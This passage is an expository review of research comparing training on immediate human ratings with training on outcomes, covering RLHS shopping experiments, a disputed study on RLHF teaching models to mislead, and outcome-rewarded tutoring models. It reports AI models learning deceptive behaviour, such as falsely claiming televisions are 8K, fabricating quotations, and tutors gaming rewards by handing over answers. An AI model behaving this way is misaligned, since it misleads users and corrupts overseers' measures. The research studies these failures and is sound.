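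Detecting small differences in comprehension takes many readers. In the Mechanical Turk data, individual quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If one summary truly produces 10 points more accuracy than another, then with five readers per summary, as in that study, it would score higher only about 68% of the time, and nearly a third of the training labels would be wrong. With 50 readers per summary, it would score higher about 93% of the time, but each preference pair would require 100 quizzes.

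## Training experiments that compare immediate ratings with outcomes

The reader studies did not show what happens when a developer trains a model on people's ratings. Testing this requires at least two training runs with the same starting model and task, one using immediate judgements and the other using outcomes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of this kind. An earlier experiment compared three kinds of reward, one based on Chatbot Arena votes, but other researchers later found serious flaws in its training setup.

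### The prediction inside a rating

Advice about which television to buy helps a customer only once she acts on it. If she rates the advice right after reading it, she has to go by what she expects to happen, and much of that expectation comes from the advice itself. A model trained on her ratings can therefore get a higher reward by helping her buy a better television or, often more easily, by making her expect a better one.

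Liang and colleagues turn this into two definitions. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what she does next. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as the true features of every television in the shop. $EU(s,z)$ is the utility she can expect if the world is $s$ and she acts on $z$. The **foresight value** averages this utility over her own beliefs about the world, $b(s \mid z)$:

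$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The **hindsight value** averages the same utility over a separate model of the world, $P^W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Both averages depend on her state of mind, because what the chatbot told her affects what she buys. The foresight value also depends on how good the purchase looks to her, which the chatbot's claims also affect.

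In one of the paper's sample conversations, a customer needs an 8K screen, but the shop's three televisions are all 4K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them were 8K, and the simulated customer bought the cheaper of the two for $1,021. Suppose that a television that meets her need is worth 1 to her, one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If she is 95% sure that the claim is true, the false answer has a foresight value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, but its hindsight value is −1 because the television is 4K. An honest answer that none of the three is 8K has a value of 0 on both measures, because she would buy nothing. A preference pair labelled by foresight would therefore train the model to make the false claim, while one labelled by hindsight would train it to be honest.

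Waiting to see whether real customers regret their purchases would be slow and, in medicine or finance, unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore use a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model simulates the customer's decision and its result, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a label.

They argue that the simulation can remove the incentive to mislead even if it is inaccurate. When the simulator runs without seeing the conversation, nothing the chatbot writes can improve the simulated television. A simulator that wrongly gave some televisions an 8K screen could still train the chatbot to recommend the wrong product, but it would do so whether or not the chatbot had described the product truthfully.

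They also prove a bound on how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose that each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and that the reward at any step lies within a range of width $R$. After the evaluator has seen $N$ steps of consequences, everything still to come can change the comparison between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, that is 9 for an evaluator who sees no consequences, about 1.1 for one who sees 20 steps, and 0.05 for one who sees 50. The result covers only the effect of cutting the future short. It assumes that the steps the evaluator sees are accurate, so it guarantees nothing for a simulator that gets them wrong.

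### Three advice tasks

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice. Each has ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. In every conversation, the customer has a requirement and chooses one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full table of features, but the customer can learn about them only by asking, and in some versions also has to ask for the prices.

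Each task had about 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and the rest for validation. No people took part at this stage. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the judge. The judge read conversations with the chatbots of two rival stores and chose the store with the more satisfactory service. In the immediate arm, it chose as soon as the customer had made a decision. In the hindsight arm, it first learned whether the chosen item met the customer's requirement.

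Both arms used conversations from the target task and the same judge, so the experiment tests only the third property, whether the judge has observed a result or is predicting one. It does not test domain match, because neither arm used generic preference data.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the chatbots, with DPO and also with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for the sampling-and-scoring loop of RLHF. They scored each test conversation by its true utility to the customer. Leaving without a purchase scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

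The online-shop results for Llama-2-7B were as follows, with satisfaction ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Judge's information | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
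| DPO | Hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction to nearly perfect levels while utility fell. The resulting advice left customers worse off than if they had ignored the chatbot and left, which would have scored 0. This is overoptimization in the strict sense, and Bai and colleagues found only early signs of it.

PPO did significantly more damage than DPO when the labels were immediate. One plausible reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and can find false claims that earn a high reward, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. With hindsight labels, the two methods reached the same utility.

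The third row of the table supports the claim about imperfect simulators. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, it was less accurate than the 70-billion-parameter model, but utility still ended up positive. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate labels also raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight labels raised utility.

### A test with 200 people

A language model's satisfaction ratings might differ from a person's, so Liang and colleagues tested two of the trained chatbots, both versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, with 200 people recruited online. For each of ten shopping scenarios from the test set, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate judgements and ten others used the one trained on hindsight judgements.

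Each person received a requirement, could ask about the relevant feature or the price, and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They then bought something or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the item. The regret rate is the share of returns.

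| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots are indistinguishable in the first row, the one a developer would normally see, because the difference of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error. But the chatbot trained on immediate judgements left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, and buyers returned nearly two thirds of their purchases.

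The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is especially informative because the same people rated the same conversation both times, and only what they knew had changed. Ratings of the other chatbot hardly changed. Its immediate ratings also correlated with true utility, whereas those of the first chatbot showed no significant correlation. So the weak relationship between ratings and results in the reader studies may depend partly on how developers trained the model that wrote the text. People can rate honest advice fairly well right away, but their ratings are much less useful when the advice contains false claims they can't check.

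Liang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 80% across the ten scenarios for the first chatbot and 0% for the second.

Liang and colleagues report a p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$ for the difference in utility, which overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 200 people as independent. Everyone in the same scenario with the same chatbot drew on the same pre-written answers, so the test is closer to a comparison of ten conversations than of a hundred. The hindsight chatbot did better in most of the ten, so the direction of the result is probably right. The purchases were also imaginary, so people who chose badly lost no money.

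The researchers checked the simulated judge in a separate study. Thirty people compared the two stores in each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. The model's purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%. Using the majority view also hides how often individual raters disagreed.

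### Honesty on other tests

After training only on the shop, the models were tested on several tasks unrelated to shopping. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Compared with the original model, training on immediate judgements lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, while hindsight training raised it. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise if an answer contains invented information. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on this test was as follows:

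| Model | Question answering | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Trained on immediate judgements | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Trained on hindsight | 58% | 62% | 60% |

Training on immediate judgements accounts for most of the gap between the two trained models on question answering and summaries. It lowered accuracy by 7 points on each task, to about the level of guessing on a yes/no question, while hindsight training raised accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. On dialogue, hindsight training accounts for most of the gap, raising accuracy by 4 points, while training on immediate judgements lowered it by 1.

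TrustLLM, a broader collection of tests, includes one in which the model judges whether particular uses of personal information are acceptable. The model's score, a correlation, was 0.615 before training, 0.603 after training on immediate judgements and 0.664 after training on hindsight judgements. Liang and colleagues describe these results as strong generalisation beyond the training domain. That description seems generous for hindsight labels, since most of the gains are small. More worryingly, training on 10,000 preference pairs about televisions, laptops and other products was enough to make a model worse at recognising invented facts in other domains.

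### Is it hindsight or just information?

The judge in the hindsight arm saw the simulated outcome and also knew whether the item had the required feature, which was in the product table from the start. A judge who read the table before rating could have caught the false claim about the 8K screen without any simulation, so comparing the two arms can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of knowing the truth.

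The distinction affects what a developer should pay for. If a document shows whether the advice is right, giving raters that document may be enough. But someone has to observe or simulate the result to learn whether a patient will understand a leaflet or a student will solve the next problem, because no document records this. The shop is easy to simulate because the outcome is a single fact, available immediately, whereas predicting what a particular reader will misunderstand is much harder.

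One of the paper's examples shows how incomplete hindsight can fail. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two that qualified, at $950 and $770, and a third for which the table didn't specify the racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight claimed that the $950 model was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, under the experiment's formula. The customer would still have been satisfied afterwards, because the dishwasher had adjustable racks and they never learned about the cheaper one.

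This hindsight is partial because it covers only the item the customer bought. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the judge sees the full set of information, and found that ratings matched utility more closely. Real outcomes nearly always give only partial hindsight. For example, a clinic can find out whether patients understood the leaflet they received, but not how well they would have understood a different one.

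Simulated outcomes have another weakness if developers train the simulator on preferences. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests a language model that lists the possible results of an action and gives each a probability. In one example, a robot uses the model's probability of a hazard to decide whether to push an object. The model's probabilities were initially close to the true ones. The researchers then trained it on comparisons between pairs of outcomes, in which a truthful judge chose according to a criterion such as realism. Afterwards, the model put 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability on outcomes that never occur in the given situation, and the robot held back from safe pushes.

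Comparisons are a natural way to improve a simulator, because it is easier to choose the more realistic of two outcomes than to estimate how often a rare outcome happens. In RLHS, errors in the resulting simulator could systematically penalise good advice, for example by making a safe choice look dangerous, but they would not reward the chatbot for false descriptions.

### Human approval and correct answers

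In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with a general reward, a task-specific reward and a reward for correctness. Its design appears to match this comparison even more closely. The results became widely known as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but they now need to be read alongside the criticism of the training setup.

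The main task was reading comprehension. Each question in the QuALITY dataset refers to a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on example arguments and then trained it with PPO on one of three rewards:

- The general reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena.
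- The task-specific reward came from a reward model trained on 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, made without a time limit.
- The correctness reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

The task-specific reward differs from the general one in the domain of its labels, but also in their form, since it uses individual evaluations instead of comparisons. The correctness reward uses an answer key in place of people's opinions.

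A second task, programming, had no large set of human evaluations. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them with a reward for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two humans' verdicts (0.63). It is technically an outcome signal, because it comes from running the program. The correctness reward required passing all the tests, on average 34 per problem.

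The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to evaluate the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and access to the passage, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The output's accuracy barely changed after training on any of the three imperfect rewards, but the evaluators approved of it more often.

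| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two easiest programming tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they measure how convincing the mistakes were. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators were not putting in less effort.

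Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes switched answers partway through its argument. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer, often with invented quotations or statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote. The programming result shows a problem with outcome signals too, because a reward for passing two easy tests has the same weakness as the five-question quiz about the medical summary.

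When the models were trained on correctness instead, accuracy rose in both tasks, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Wen and colleagues evaluated these models on 160 of the original 250 questions. On the reading task, the model had learned to choose better answers but not to explain them, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. Someone who compared the models only by human approval could easily have discarded the more accurate one. Evaluators accepted wrong outputs from these models far less often than from the models trained on the imperfect rewards.

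### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend this work and found problems in its code. During PPO training, the code cut each passage to roughly the first 480 tokens. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. The model being trained could therefore rarely have worked out the right answer, even if the reward strongly favoured correct answers.

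The reward models had even less information, since their input included the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. The original team's released model chose B 88.5% of the time even before RLHF.

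They first reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls slightly. Then they gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

This result suggests that a reward model trained on general human preferences can greatly improve accuracy on a specific task, provided it is given the evidence. But Chandna and colleagues also prompted their reward model to judge whether the answer was correct, so the experiment was not a pure test of general preferences.

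Their explanation of the original result is less well supported than their criticism of it. They attribute the misleading behaviour in the setting they studied entirely to the missing text. But they also ran a version with the new model and prompts in which they cut the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but either the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed to the misleading pattern. They did not test those two changes separately.

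The replication by Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the passage. In the programming task, the original study's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Most descriptions were complete, so missing text is a smaller problem there, and the programming result is the most reliable part of the original evidence.

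The original team replied that flawed supervision was part of the design. They said their reward model lacked the passage because real evaluators with little time can't check a long document either, and earlier research had restricted human judges in a similar way. They added that popular training software commonly truncates texts, that companies with small computing budgets may do the same, and that they had never explicitly rewarded deception.

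The first point is a fair defence of the reward model. It doesn't explain why the model being trained should also lack the passage, and a developer who noticed the omission would fix it. Wen and colleagues also presented their work as a test of standard RLHF practice, and their paper did not mention the missing text. The experiment still shows what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the facts, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens in practice. Its comparison of general with task-specific rewards is also hard to interpret, because neither reward model was given the passage the questions were about.

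Chandna and colleagues accept the broader claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that production systems trained on user feedback have already misled users. RLHS supports the same claim with an experiment that explicitly hid the product table from customers but showed it to the chatbot. The chatbot learned not to tell customers the truth, even though it had the information to do so.

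### Using people's replies as hindsight

Users' replies to a chatbot provide a kind of hindsight about its previous answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains on these replies. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only a yes or no. The model gives a different kind of answer, and the user repeats the instruction.

The method gives the same model the original request together with the user's complaint, then compares the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the complaint. If the first word of a rambling answer has a probability of 0.5 without the complaint and 0.05 with it, the difference in log probability is −2.3, a strong sign that the word was part of the problem. Training moves the model towards the answers it would have given with the user's reaction in its input. This requires no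 labelling and corrects each token separately, whereas an ordinary preference pair supplies one label for a whole answer.

Such data matches the target task if it comes from the product's own users, and the reactions are real. But it records only what users noticed during the conversation, which can include a broken instruction or a program that crashes at once. The customer who mistakenly believes she has found an 8K television has no reason to complain until it arrives, and by then the conversation is usually over.

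## Training models on what learners and readers understand

Students who have misunderstood fractions usually don't know it, so they are unlikely to complain about the teaching. Teachers check by setting another problem. The problem has a definite right answer and the result arrives within minutes, which makes tutoring a natural place to train a language model on outcomes. Researchers have built several tutors this way since 2025, but in nearly all of them the student is another language model.

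### Predicting the student's next answer

In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on predictions of whether a student would answer correctly. Their dialogues came from MathDial, a dataset in which crowd workers played tutors and GPT-3.5 played students who had made a mistake on a school mathematics problem.

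For each tutor turn, they collected four candidate replies. One was the crowd worker's own, one came from GPT-4o with detailed instructions about good teaching, and two came from small Llama models with a generic prompt. Each candidate $m$ then received two scores. The first, $y_m$, is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct. It comes from LLMKT, a language model for knowledge tracing, which means estimating from a student's earlier answers which skills they have mastered. The second, $r_m$, is GPT-4o's overall mark for teaching quality, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4o marked each reply using a rubric that covers accuracy, progress, identifying the error, giving a hint, withholding the final answer and encouragement. A weight $\lambda$ combines the two scores:

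$$s_m = \lambda\, y_m + (1-\lambda)\, r_m$$

Scarlatos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4o's replies, then ran DPO on 9,662 preference pairs, with $\lambda = 0.5$. Two candidates became a pair if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1.

In one test problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has miscalculated her profit. GPT-4o's reply gave the profit on a half dozen and an instruction to recalculate the total. The trained model's reply was a question about a smaller step, dividing $50 by 2. Both replies got full marks on the rubric, but LLMKT's estimate of the chance of a correct answer was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained model's. Their combined scores would be 0.795 and 0.92, far enough apart to form a pair with the trained model's reply as the preferred one.

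| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Rubric mark out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama, imitating GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| Llama, after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

The trained model raised the predicted chance of a correct answer by 0.16 over GPT-4o, or about a third, with almost no loss in teaching quality. Scarlatos and colleagues also repeated the training with five values of $\lambda$, the weight on predicted correctness, from 0 to 1. Higher values generally raised predicted correctness and lowered the rubric mark. However, raising $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1 brought no further gain in predicted correctness, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 made the rubric mark worse, so a little of each signal seems to have helped with the other.

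This last experiment keeps the dialogues and candidates the same but changes both the model that labels them and what it assesses. The first model judges the teaching, and the second predicts the result. The experiment doesn't test domain match, because no version used generic preference data, or observed results, because no student, real or simulated, replied to the new messages.

There are good reasons to doubt that 0.65 means more learning. LLMKT scored both the training pairs and the final test, so some of the gain may be overoptimization of LLMKT. Scoring the test with a second student model could have revealed this. LLMKT is also only moderately accurate. Given one turn that the student got right and one that they got wrong, it ranks the correct one higher about 76% of the time, and GPT-3.5 played the students in that test. Most importantly, the tutor can make a correct answer more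 likely by asking an easier question, whether or not the student learns anything, and only the rubric discourages this.

Human evaluation was inconclusive. Two university students ranked replies at 50 points in the dialogues by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, without knowing their source. On average they ranked the trained model first, but their rankings correlated at only 0.06 with each other and 0.08 with LLMKT's. Scarlatos and colleagues call the absence of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

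### Rewarding what the student can do after a lesson

A tutor model can also learn from entire conversations. In Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues' *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tutors a student, played by Llama-3.1-8B, on a problem that the student usually gets wrong. After the conversation, the student attempts the problem several times. The tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a fixed penalty if any of the judge models that read the conversation finds that the tutor gave away the answer or taught badly. The researchers ran eight conversations per problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

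| Reward | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Solve rate alone | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Solve rate, penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Solve rate, penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Judges alone | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

These rows compare outcomes with judgements on the same task, though the student is simulated. A tutor trained only on the judgements left the student worse at solving the problem than an untrained tutor did. A tutor trained only on the outcomes told the student the answer nine times out of ten. That is the quickest way to raise the solve rate, because the student retakes the same problem with the conversation still in view. This tutor also found subtler shortcuts, such as asking the student for a trivial last sum like 2 + 3.

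Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that the fault lies in the test. Their method, EDUARDO, changes two things about it. The student gets a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story, and a placeholder replaces everything the tutor wrote, so that the student can use only its own side of the conversation. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the student's success rate on the new problem before the lesson and $p_{\text{post}}$ the rate afterwards, the reward for an improvement is based on

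$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student who improves from 25% to 55% has risen by 30 of a possible 75 percentage points, a gain of 0.4. Dividing by the possible improvement makes progress on hard and easy problems comparable.

A tutor trained on the new test alone still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, with the same simulated gain as the full method. Handing over the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so nothing in training discouraged it. Perhaps students were also copying the solution into their own messages, where the placeholder couldn't hide it. Macina and colleagues therefore kept a rule that any conversation with a false statement or a handed-over solution gets a penalty instead of the learning gain. Because the rule no longer conflicts with the reward, one setting worked for models from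 4 to 27 billion parameters.

The resulting tutors did well on tests of teaching style. A separate reward model scored the 27-billion-parameter version's replies higher than those of human teachers 89% of the time, compared with 82% before training. The tutor also more than doubled how often it asked students to justify an answer, although no part of the reward refers to this. But it learned to stop withdrawing its support and assigning independent work. Withdrawing support helps students in later lessons, and the reward covers only one lesson, so even a well-designed outcome signal can discourage good teaching if the benefits come after the measurement ends.

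### How closely simulated students match real ones

A tutor trained this way has learned to teach Llama, and whether that helps a thirteen-year-old depends on how similarly Llama and the child respond. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how closely simulated students matched real ones, using about 1,900 chats between middle-school students and trained tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform used in British schools. They gave each simulator the start of a real conversation, had it write the student's next message, and compared that with the student's real message.

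Their simplest simulator was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. It chose the same type of action as the student, such as answering or asking for information, 50% of the time. A small Llama model fine-tuned on real chats and then trained with DPO did so 68% of the time. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given an example conversation to copy. GPT-4.1 also gave too many correct answers.

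All the simulators were bad at reproducing students' mistakes. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 reproduced it 2% of the time and the best fine-tuned model 8%. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even when its prompt summarised the student's behaviour in that same conversation. No simulator could predict every mistake, since the same student might answer differently on another day, and the highest achievable score is unknown. Still, much of tutoring consists of finding out what a student has misunderstood, and a tutor can't practise that on a simulated student whose misunderstandings differ from those of real students.

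Macina and colleagues give their simulated student no role to play, so the tutor trains on mistakes the model really makes rather than acted ones. However, a small language model's mistakes may differ from a child's. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list further problems that make the tutor look better than it is, including simulators that already know the answer, simulators that learn at an unrealistic speed, and judges that share the simulator's biases.

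Fitting a simulated student to real student records can make it more useful for training a tutor. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) has a tutor offer guidance on a wrong move from a real player's record. A simulated student then proposes a revised move, and the tutor's reward depends on how much higher the chess program Stockfish rates that move than the original. The researchers trained one tutor with a simulator fitted to student records and another with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and kept everything else the same. Human experts judged the guidance from the first tutor better than that from either the second or a tutor with no reinforcement learning. The comparison between the two trained tutors isolates the effect of the simulator, but the experts did not assess whether anyone's chess improved.

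### Trials in real classrooms

Few studies of language-model tutoring measure what real students learn. Adak and colleagues examined 88 papers and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured human learning. One paper tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the others had different aims, such as building better simulators, so a paper that didn't measure learning did not necessarily fall short.

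*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports one of the more careful trials, run in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 165 students to receive either written hints or live tutoring by chat whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. In each session, they randomly assigned students in the tutoring group again, to messages either written by a human tutor or drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Human tutors read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

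| Support after a mistake | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, students who had worked with LearnLM scored 5.5 points higher than those who had worked with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval is −1.4 to 12.4, so the advantage is likely but not established. The two groups did almost equally well on the repeated question, where a correct answer may show only that the student followed the conversation. This supports Macina and colleagues' decision to test students on something new.

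The trial compares observed results for the same students on the same platform, but it tests LearnLM together with an expert tutor who could overrule it. It also can't show what training on outcomes achieves, because the team used a fixed version of LearnLM and collected the results to evaluate it. The methods they describe include no step that trains the model on students' answers or tutors' edits.

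The result is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested an experimental LearnLM 2.0 Flash on their simulated student, and it raised the solve rate by only 4.3 points, less than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did. The classroom trial used a LearnLM model built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its students did at least as well as those with human tutors. The versions may differ, and the human supervisors may have contributed to the students' results. But a developer who chose between tutors by simulated solve rate would have rejected LearnLM.

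In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, real students' results fed into an algorithm that chose the difficulty of practice problems, but not into the chatbot (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All the students had the same chatbot, which the team had prompted to avoid giving answers to students who hadn't made an effort. The algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for half of the students, while the other half worked through the problems in a fixed order.

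The algorithm estimates a student's starting level, learning speed and highest attainable level. After each problem, it updates these estimates using a language model's count of serious attempts and assessment of the student's chats. It then simulates many sequences of difficulty levels and assigns a problem at the first level of the best one. Chung and colleagues had set the algorithm's parameters using data from an earlier group of students. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Data from learners can therefore train part of a tutoring system in a way that improves exam results, but nobody has yet shown this for the language model that chats with students.

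### Whether learners like what teaches them

Ratings would be an easy substitute for exams if students preferred the help that taught them most. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training to be tutors. In seven online lessons, some learners could request feedback from GPT-3.5 on their written answers. The great majority of those who rated it called it helpful. After adjusting for keener learners' tendency to request more feedback, the researchers found significant benefits of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations on the final test in two of the seven lessons.

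Some of the other five lessons had few participants, so the results don't prove that the feedback failed in those five. But developers can't use ratings that are positive nearly everywhere to identify which lessons work. Adak and colleagues report a similar gap with an earlier tutor called Ruffle&Riley, which students found more engaging than reading, although they learned no more from it in the short term.

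Good teaching sometimes annoys students. In the British trial, 44.3% of the supervisors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after a student wanted to move on. One supervisor described children who had the right answer and just wanted to leave. A model trained on immediate ratings from those students might learn to stop asking these questions. It is unclear whether that would harm their learning, because the trial had no group that received LearnLM's messages unedited, and a student who gives up learns nothing from more questions.

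Simulated ratings add more error. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, asked six models to predict how 321 Japanese high-school students had rated feedback on biology questions. For individual students, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was often only about 0.1. Showing a model six of the student's other ratings helped, but the highest correlation was still 0.479. The models tended to overrate detailed feedback full of symbols.

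Yet researchers are already building on simulated preferences. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, released a benchmark in which a language model plays students choosing between tutors' answers in different styles. For 204 of these choices, two of the researchers also guessed which answer the described student would prefer. The model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, roughly 70–74% of the time. This is a reasonable test of whether the model follows a written profile, but no student took part and nobody measured learning.

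### Simplified text and the missing quiz

Researchers who train models to simplify text have mostly used rewards that need no reader at all. The Flesch–Kincaid grade is a common choice:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The sentence "The drug lowered the risk of stroke" has seven words and eight syllables, which gives a grade of about 0.6. Replacing "lowered" with "raised" removes a syllable and brings the grade down to −1.1, so a model rewarded by this formula alone would score higher for the dangerous error. The formula also doesn't measure whether the text defines its terms, keeps the main finding or presents its points in a sensible order.

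*Health Text Simplification* (2024) deals with part of this problem by combining the grade with a score for how closely the text's meaning matches the original. It uses the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A text with a perfect 1.0 for readability and 0.1 for meaning gets 0.18, while an ordinary average would give it 0.55.

RLAM, the method in *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024), rewards short sentences and common words when a model rewrites scientific abstracts. When the researchers used a readability formula as the reward instead, the model collapsed into writing very short summaries. They didn't consider human raters, reasoning that readability is easier to quantify than human preference. Sentence length and word frequency are easier to quantify, but neither measures whether a person has understood the text.

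Some teams have tested readers' comprehension only after training, and never used it as a reward. *Keep it Simple* (2021) rewarded a model for fluent, simple text that kept the important content. People then completed a comprehension task 18% faster with the model's texts than with the originals, without losing accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues used automatic scores to develop their simplifier and quizzed readers afterwards.

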